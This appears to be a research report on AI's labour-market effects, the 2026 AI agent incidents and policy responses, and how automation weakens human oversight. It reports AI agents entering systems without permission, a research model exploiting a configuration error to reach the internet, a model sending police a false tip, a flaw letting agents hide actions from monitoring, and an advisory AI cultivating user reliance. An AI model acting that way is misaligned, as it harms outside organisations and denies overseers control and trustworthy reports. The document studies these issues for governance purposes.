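The table applies the approximate formulas to the substantial scenario, halving one number at a time. These calculations are not in the paper.

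| Change | Productivity gain | Fall in cognitive employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Employers use AI half as much ($d$) | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| AI does half as much work alone ($\psi$) | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| AI saves half as much on each task ($a$) | 1.6% | 4.3% |

AI failures protect jobs only if they lead employers to use AI less. When employers use AI half as much, displacement also halves. When failures make AI less useful but employers don't cut back, the economy loses half of its productivity gain and cognitive workers lose almost as many jobs as before. Hidden failures could produce this result, because employers would keep automating without knowing how little they gained.

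The model assumes that AI saves the same amount whether it works alone or helps a person, so putting people in charge of more tasks appears to have no downside in the third row. In practice, checking the AI's work takes time, so $a$ would probably fall as well.

To include the employer's response, an analyst could replace $d$ with

$$d_{\text{actual}} = d\,(1 - \beta v)$$

where $v$ is the number of failures that employers notice and $\beta$ is how strongly each one discourages them. If 50 visible failures reduce use by half, $\beta$ is 0.01. If nobody notices the failures, $v$ is zero and use doesn't change, however much damage they do. And if failures become more common as employers use AI more, this forms a balancing loop, since each increase in use also creates a reason to cut back.

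One rule in the model could limit automation. A firm would return a task to a worker if the cost of capital rose relative to wages by more than the saving from AI, so a large enough fall in $a$ would reverse some automation. But firms take the split between automation and assistance as given, so they cannot respond to a worrying incident by adding a person to check the AI's work.

Modeling sudden failures would require another change, because all three scenarios assume that AI use grows smoothly. An analyst could make $d$ drop for several months after an incident. Employers in the model would then rehire gradually, since they advertise only some of the missing posts each month. The result would probably still understate the damage, because people's skills don't fade in the model while AI does their work.

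### Employment among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined records of millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

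The 19% gap compares young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 130, a 19% gap would put the more exposed ones at about 105, and both groups would have grown. Much of the gap could also come from people whom employers never hired.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the relative decline at 16%. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people to do it, a distinction represented by $\psi$ in the Anthropic Institute's model. Employers had also changed the number of jobs much more than pay, as they do in the model when pay is slow to change. The model can't reproduce the age difference because it treats all workers in an occupational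 group as identical.

Remote work might explain part of the gap. Many of the computer jobs that AI can do are also ones people can do from home, and beginners may be harder to train remotely. If this made employers less willing to hire beginners, young people in exposed occupations would fall behind even if AI had no effect. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in such occupations in the US and UK from 2022. The timing allows for this explanation, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

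In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis without occupations suited to remote work, and separately without technology firms, because technology hiring had slumped. The gap remained. They also controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that cut all its hiring because of high interest rates would not by itself produce the gap. These checks make it unlikely that remote work explains the whole gap, but they are less informative about how much it contributes in the excluded occupations, which probably include many of those most exposed to AI.

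### Why adoption figures don't settle the question

US Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. Korinek and colleagues use these surveys to set the starting level of adoption, $d$. They set it at only 10% because the surveys count a firm as a user even if it uses AI for a few tasks and only some of the time.

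Low adoption could mean that employers distrust AI, but also that they find it expensive or haven't learned to use it. High adoption doesn't prove that AI is reliable, since employers may not know about its failures. The surveys would also count a firm that lets AI suggest email replies the same as one that lets it approve loans, although a control failure at the second could do far more harm.

Current data fit all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. AI's weak effects so far could mean that it will change little or that a large change has just begun. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which scenario the economy is following, although other economic shocks might hide the early signs, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

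### Linking failures to employment

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that studies like the one of ADP records compare employment trends with an occupation's exposure to AI or use of it. Exposure does not measure how often AI fails. Customer service and bookkeeping might be equally exposed even if AI systems broke their operators' rules ten times as often in one as in the other. The studies therefore cannot show whether control failures have saved jobs, eliminated them or made no difference.

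The gap for young workers is weak evidence of how reliable AI is, because payroll records look much the same under at least three explanations. AI may have become reliable enough to do junior work alone. It may instead still make so many mistakes that employers keep experienced staff to catch them and save money by hiring fewer beginners. That could eventually leave too few people able to check the work. Or employers may be hiring fewer beginners because they expect better AI next year, however often it fails now.

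To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to match payroll records with information about which AI system each firm uses, what it lets the system do alone, and when the system fails. After a serious failure in one supplier's system, they could then follow the firms that use it and compare them with similar firms that use another supplier's. If the affected firms reduced the system's permissions and hired more people, visible failures would have slowed displacement. If they reduced its permissions without hiring anyone, the remaining staff might be working harder.

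Such a study would still miss failures that firms have not noticed, because firms cannot report them. Independent reviewers could recheck a random sample of the AI's work at each firm and compare the errors they find with those the firm already knew about. Researchers could then test whether firms that miss more errors cut more jobs.

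## How AI incidents change regulation and deployment

When an AI system does damage, governments may tighten the rules and companies may restrict the system, which could make later failures rarer or milder. In the UK scenario Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to safety research and shared standards, while in Take-Off, another of the UK scenarios, people in a race dismiss the warnings. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, so both scenarios can now be compared with real events.

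### The incidents of 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without permission. OpenAI did not notice the breach until August and told the Australian government in September. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

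In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Google also made disclosures about their own systems. In October, news emerged that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government websites and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

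These incidents were control failures but fell far short of loss of control. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage. All of them would probably be deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
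|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | Control failure |
| June | A US congressman introduces the FRONTIER Act on AI safety | Proposed law |
| 6 July | Illinois signs its law on AI audits | Binding law |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Control failure |
| August | Australia's parliament sets up a committee on AI | Investigation |
| September | OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare breach | Company decision |
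| September | An OpenAI research model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses training | Control failure, then company decision |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary promise |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Company decision |
| 14 October | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |
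| 10 November | Australia's government accepts 18 recommendations on AI incidents | Plan for a law |

### Company decisions and voluntary promises

OpenAI's own decisions took effect fastest. It had paused part of its training in August, and after the September incident it paused training of its most capable models. It cut off the models' internet access, one of the mildest forms of containment, and had teams of AI agents try to break out so that engineers could fix the weaknesses they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the exercise helped them too. OpenAI resumed training less than two weeks after the incident. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

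A developer under competitive pressure can therefore still slow down. But OpenAI could reverse each of these decisions at any time, and a pause of under two weeks gives rivals little chance to catch up, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for six months.

The accord of 29 September covers more companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and its measures include internal and external safety auditors. It is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

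### Investigations

An investigation can force a company to reveal information it would prefer to keep private. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas are each more than 50 pages long and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

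The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. That power is better suited to a case where a company misleads its customers about safety than to a break-in at an organisation that never bought the product. An FTC investigation might therefore expose the causes of an incident without giving the victim any remedy.

In Australia, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal controls, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. In a letter to the prime minister, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks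 of AI companies* (2026).

### Binding law

In the US Senate, a bipartisan AI safety bill seemed close in early September. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it within a week. The negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In early December, AP still found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain.

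Australia went further, but its new rules are also still plans. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. One recommendation says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on the news blog Bot Mutiny. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting this recommendation does not create a duty to report or set a start date. The government plans to introduce the necessary bill in 2027.

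A federal law passed in response to an incident could also weaken existing protection. If it replaced strict state rules with looser ones, companies in those states would have fewer duties than before. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. A House bill under revision in November would keep stricter state laws and override only those less strict than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

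### Whether the incidents caused the responses

Some apparent responses to the incidents began too early to have been caused by them. Illinois signed its audit law before the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, also dates from June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill since the incidents, but it had published the underlying ideas in June. The FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026).

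Australia had also announced several AI safety priorities before the Medicare breach became public, including a legal duty on companies to design for safety (GovTech Review, *Government's AI safety priorities announced*). Its parliament set up the AI committee in August, a month before anybody in government knew of the breach. The committee therefore could not have been a response to that breach, which happened in June, though it could have been a response to the July break-in.

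Other events added to the pressure. On 22 June, cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was shortening the time between when a software flaw is discovered and when attackers use it. *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, urges leaders to strengthen their defences immediately. Criminals' use of AI tools would justify such a warning even if every AI system obeyed its operators.

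US politics is even harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which people often dislike for their use of power and water. It is therefore unclear from the poll how many voters were worried about AI agents.

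A limit on chip exports to China was the AI measure most likely to pass by the end of the year, and it gained support from an unrelated scandal. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, but over risks to young people's safety and mental health.

The Medicare breach has the clearest causal link to a policy. The Australian government ordered its review after OpenAI reported the breach, and the recommendations address problems that the breach exposed, such as the lack of any duty to report it. The government already intended to legislate, but the breach probably made its plans more specific and gave them more political support. The FRONTIER Act may be changing in a similar way. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to expand incident reporting, though her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Her version also covers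 AI systems that help build their successors, a change that has little to do with break-ins.

### How the two scenarios compare with 2026

Events in 2026 fit parts of both scenarios. Companies paused, senators negotiated and Australia's government promised a regulator, so people did not dismiss the warnings as they do in Take-Off. But Take-Off also includes a race with China, and a similar concern about competition affected US policy. AP reports that Trump resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition.

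Augmented Growth predicts the safety work better than it predicts the shared standards. OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses after its incidents. But Australia's proposals are national, and the Five Eyes statement gives security advice without setting a common standard for AI developers.

The comparison is a limited test because most of the well-documented incidents involved one company, and most of the documented responses come from two countries. The incidents also did little direct damage. In *Diplomacy*, a Centre for Future Generations scenario, an escaped agent causes only small losses, but the political reaction is strong enough to produce a treaty. Real governments might need a more damaging incident before agreeing to one, or they might need more than five months.

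CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* makes a related claim about the real world, that meaningful cooperation between countries may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force leaders to act. The reason it gives is that rivals distrust each other and can't easily check compliance, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show what kind of model is being trained inside. An incident might make leaders more willing to sign an agreement, but it wouldn't make compliance easier to check, so an agreement made soon afterwards could collapse once the fear fades.

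### Adoption, revenue and hiring

Incidents could also slow job displacement if they made employers trust AI less. The data described so far can't show whether incidents have had this effect. The ADP payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied end in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and the Census Bureau adoption figures that Korinek and colleagues used are from late 2025.

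The effect on adoption may well be small. The OpenAI agents escaped during training and testing, while employers use finished products with narrower permissions. A firm whose AI system sorts invoices may conclude that a break-in by a research model is irrelevant to its own risk. The victims were also outsiders, so the developer's paying customers lost little. Unchanged adoption would therefore be weak evidence about how employers react when an AI system damages their own business.

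Revenue is a poor measure of trust. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers before an incident, and in the next three months 50 leave because of it while 200 join because a new model is better. Revenue probably rises, even though the developer lost 5% of its original customers because of the incident. Revenue can also fall without any loss of trust, for instance because the developer has delayed a release.

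Investors' views of AI safety would be hard to detect in share prices from late 2026, because Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned over the scandal.

Interest rates and other factors also affect hiring. Comparing the customers of different suppliers would not separate the effect of incidents from these other causes well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents in the same months. It might be better to compare firms that let agents act on the internet with firms that use the same models only to draft text, since a break-in gives the first group more reason to worry.

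### Visibility and attribution

An incident can't prompt a response until someone notices it. OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare breach. It notified the government by writing to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which reposts an Australian news report. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, before the government had any formal notice.

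OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are failures that could have done harm but didn't. The review used only public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

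Better reporting will make the number of known incidents rise at first. Suppose AI agents cause 40 break-ins in one year and companies report a quarter of them, or 10. The next year, a new law raises the reporting rate to 80%, and safeguards cut break-ins to 30. Officials now receive 24 reports, so anyone relying on the published figures could think the problem had more than doubled, even though the law is working and break-ins have fallen.

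Attribution means working out which system caused an incident and who is responsible for it. A website's owner may see only unusual activity on the site, while the developer has records of what its agent did. OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions tied to its agents. Some of them might otherwise never have learned who was responsible.

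Legal responsibility is less clear, because criminal liability often depends on what a person intended or knew. Australian police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no existing law, although several Australian experts wanted a prosecution. One of the 18 recommendations is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm.

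### Delay, rivalry and who bears the cost

A late response may address systems that developers have already replaced. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the Australian government had planned to pass its law in early 2027. That would be much faster than the EU, but still at least half a year after the breach.

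Reporting deadlines have to be even shorter. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers typically exploit a software flaw about ten hours after it is detected, down from two and a half years. The government learned of the Medicare breach roughly three months after it happened. The government probably caused some of the delays itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

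The delay continues after a law passes, because people still have to implement it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find the people to test AI models and investigate incidents. A regulator that can impose large penalties but has few qualified investigators might learn of an incident in time and still misjudge its cause.

Competition affects how long any restriction lasts. A developer that keeps its models off the internet during training may fall behind its competitors at building agents that need the internet to work, and a national law may not reach competitors abroad. Australia, for example, has limited power over developers that build their models elsewhere. An Australian parliamentary committee suggested that security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia, but this works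 only if companies want to train there.

Developers have less reason to prevent harm when outsiders pay for the damage. Suppose a developer can spend £10 million a year isolating its training systems, which would prevent an average of £30 million in damage a year. If £27 million of that damage would fall on other organisations, isolation would save the developer only £3 million, leaving it £7 million worse off. If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, isolation would leave it £20 million a year better off.

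The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of AI hacking sue. But a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue, and liability could give companies a reason to hide incidents. Australia's plans are expected to include some protection from penalties for companies that report in time.

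### Whether voluntary action was enough

The case for relying on voluntary action is that OpenAI responded quickly and the harm was small. The company stopped training, repaired its defences and contacted the affected organisations while legislators were still negotiating. Albanese himself called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Early rules could also be wrong. CFG wants stronger governance but warns that the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend and may not suit the way AI develops.

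Anthropic's draft bill is similarly cautious. It would let the US government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. The damage from an incident as small as the Medicare breach would not meet this standard, though the incident could be evidence that something worse was likely. Anthropic would be subject to the bill, so it has an interest in where the threshold lies.

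The argument against voluntary action is that it left outsiders dependent on what developers noticed and chose to reveal. Nobody outside OpenAI could make it report the Medicare breach sooner. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

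Earlier voluntary measures also failed to prevent a research model from reaching the internet in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pause in August. Stricter law might not have prevented this either, since a company that is trying to comply can still make a configuration error. The Medicare breach isn't evidence of the same failure, because it happened in June, before anyone could have learned from the other incidents.

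Nobody can yet tell whether voluntary measures made incidents rarer, because nobody has published the number of incidents relative to the amount of agent activity. If agents did ten times as much work in October as in June and caused twice as many break-ins, they would have caused fewer break-ins per task but more in total. Mandatory reporting of both incidents and activity would help answer this question. The case for legislation is strongest for reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic agree should be a legal duty, and weaker for powers to block models, for which the incidents so far provide only indirect evidence.

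## How automating work weakens human oversight

Rules about AI incidents only help if somebody notices that a system has gone wrong. Noticing depends largely on human oversight, meaning people who check what the system does and can correct or stop it. Automation can weaken oversight in four ways. Reviewers approve work they haven't understood, experts lose skills they no longer practise, firms train fewer beginners, and companies that keep slow human checks lose business to companies that drop them. Researchers have measured the first two effects much more closely than the last two.

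### Approving work without understanding it

Software companies have unusually good data on oversight because they record who checks each change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

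Output rose from 21.2 changes per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Total changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

| Share of code changes | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
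| A person commented on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it was making 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. So people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but not enough to keep up with the increase in changes.

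Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards code written with AI. When He and colleagues compared code changes by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. These results fit a general shortage of reviewer attention better than blind trust in AI's code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that share doesn't include mistakes nobody has found, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so its output probably grew more than a typical firm's would.

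A reviewer who approves code without comment may have understood it and had nothing to add, but an experiment can test understanding more directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the problem or misread the evidence of it.

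Dissanayake and colleagues heard how this habit forms in earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users. One person checked the AI's work at first, then stopped after it kept doing well. Skipping the checks saves time when errors are rare and harmless, but it also means nobody is checking when a reliable system makes its first serious mistake.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar pattern in a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to reach the right answer, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust a wrong answer more. Bengio and colleagues report that in the experiment with 2,784 participants, people who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct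 its errors.

These experiments used ordinary mistakes. An AI system trying to hide a control failure would presumably be harder to catch, although professionals with something at stake might check more carefully than volunteers.

AI developers face the same problem with their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also points out that Anthropic counts its Claude models as "leading" 26% of its research work under a definition that requires a person to supervise and approve the results, but not to understand them. One researcher's remark is weak evidence about a whole company, but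 it is still worrying because researchers at these companies are the people best placed to notice if a model interfered with its own safety tests.

### Losing skills through lack of practice

The finding that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, they studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

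In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points, so about a fifth of the expected detections were missing. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

AI may not have caused all of the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas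 found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before AI, 31.5% with it, and 30.0% after it. Six doctors did worse after AI than before it, five did better, and two stayed about the same. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%.

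The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and fade some time after doctors stop using AI.

Even a temporary loss of skill would matter in an emergency. If a hospital's AI fails, its doctors, like the Polish ones, have to work without it soon after using it. Their skills may recover within weeks, but they have to do without the AI that day. The doctors in both studies still carried out every examination themselves. People whose tasks AI has taken over completely get no such practice, so they might lose more skill.

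### Training fewer future experts

The payroll data described earlier show that employment of young people has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. If checking AI's work requires experience that people get from junior jobs, this could eventually leave too few experts to oversee AI. A limited search found no study that follows this process from hiring to oversight, so the evidence concerns separate steps.

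Some evidence supports the first step. He et al. cite research showing that it is mainly experienced developers who can evaluate and debug AI-written code, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and less experienced developers. In medicine, trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than specialists do.

Beginners who keep their jobs may also learn less when they use AI. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI did not save a significant amount of time on average. They also understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are the skills a reviewer needs. But these experiments concern one learning task, and people might catch up later.

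The Norwegian trial is more encouraging. Its seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 36.3% afterwards. The increase was not statistically significant, and the trial had no comparison group of beginners training without AI. Such a group might have improved more.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 40 senior reviewers. Four leave each year, and four people who joined as beginners eight years earlier replace them. If the firm halves its hiring of beginners today, it will still have 40 reviewers in eight years, but will then lose two a year. Even if it notices the first loss immediately and restores its hiring, the new beginners will need another eight years to qualify, and by then only 24 reviewers will be left. Meanwhile, the firm will have saved on salaries every year, and its accounts will never have shown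 the shortage.

### Losing business to firms that check less

Careful firms can lose to careless ones even when human review is worth the money. Suppose that review costs a firm £2 million a year and prevents a failure that would otherwise have a 10% chance of happening each year and cost £30 million. Review then saves an average of £3 million a year, more than it costs. But a rival that drops review has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a failure, and during that time it can charge lower prices and seem better run. The careful firm may lose its customers before the rival has a failure.

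At the company that He and colleagues studied, the pressure came from an internal target for the number of code changes. This number measured the gain in output but not the loss of human review. Towards the end of the period they studied, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Because He and colleagues did not study whether the company would have lost customers by going more slowly, their results show how a firm gives up human checks under pressure but do not show that competition forces it to.

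Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A student interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* worried about falling behind others who use AI. Expectations like these could lead people to check AI's work less, even if they are wrong about their competitors.

When customers can see failures and switch to a competitor, competition could also reward careful firms. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow rival firms with different review policies long enough to observe some serious failures.

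### Why dependence makes AI harder to stop

Oversight also requires someone willing to switch the system off. Under the containment rule introduced earlier, an operator should stop a system when the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause exceeds the loss from stopping.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI runs a country's freight network and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. At first, experienced staff can still take over, and stopping the system would cost $20 billion. The operator should stop it once the chance of disaster passes 2%, because 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. Years later, those staff have left and other industries have built their schedules around the AI. Stopping it would now cost $200 billion, so the operator should wait until the chance of disaster passes 20%.

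If the chance of disaster is 10%, waiting is cheaper on average, because the expected loss is $100 billion and stopping costs $200 billion. The operator can therefore make a sensible decision at every moment and still leave the country with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Preventing this required acting earlier, when stopping was still cheap.

Weak oversight lengthens the delay. If reviewers miss so many warning signs that the operator estimates the chance of disaster at half its true value, the operator doesn't stop until the true chance is 40%. An operator that bore only a tenth of the loss but the full cost of stopping would lose money by stopping even if disaster were certain.

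*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that dependence on AI reinforces itself. In this account, AI first handles emails and office administration, then manages departments and supply chains. Business speeds up until people can't follow it, so firms need still more AI to keep pace, and those that refuse fall behind. People lose the skills to take back control, and switching the AI off becomes more disruptive as their livelihoods come to depend on it. Each step saves time or money, but together they leave people with little say, without anyone having decided to hand over control.

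Hendrycks and colleagues support this with reasoning rather than data, and they say little about what might interrupt the loop, such as a serious failure that makes firms cut back on AI. They compare AI to power grids, which societies can't shut off without immense harm. But the comparison also suggests that dependence makes control failures more dangerous without causing them. People depend completely on power grids but still control them, because engineers understand the equipment and can isolate one part at a time.

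Reliance might also level off. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who gets advice from an AI system that can't act for itself. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, $\varepsilon$, changes each round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. For example, if $\eta$ stays at 0.10 and $\delta$ at 0.05, reliance settles at two-thirds. If reliance never fades, the person eventually follows the advice all the time.

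An AI system rewarded for approval may benefit from building a person's reliance on it, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, so a test with short sessions could miss the problem. Frequent memory resets remove the incentive, and a cap on the AI's influence limits how much control the person can lose. Neither undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed. These results are theoretical, and Oberman's model leaves out the loss of skills, which would make it harder for the person to stop relying on the AI.

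### Possible remedies

Automation could create new jobs in oversight. This happened to some extent at the company with the output target, where the number of reviewers grew by half, but it would have had to roughly triple to keep each person's workload the same. Hiring more reviewers would give each person more time, but they might still miss defects. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed hidden defects even though they didn't have hundreds of other changes to check.

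AI can also help review code. Many developers already use it this way, so there is evidence from real workplaces, though not from randomised trials. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 79% of developers used AI to understand code changes or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the growing volume of code. They don't show that it is useless either, since the interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded.

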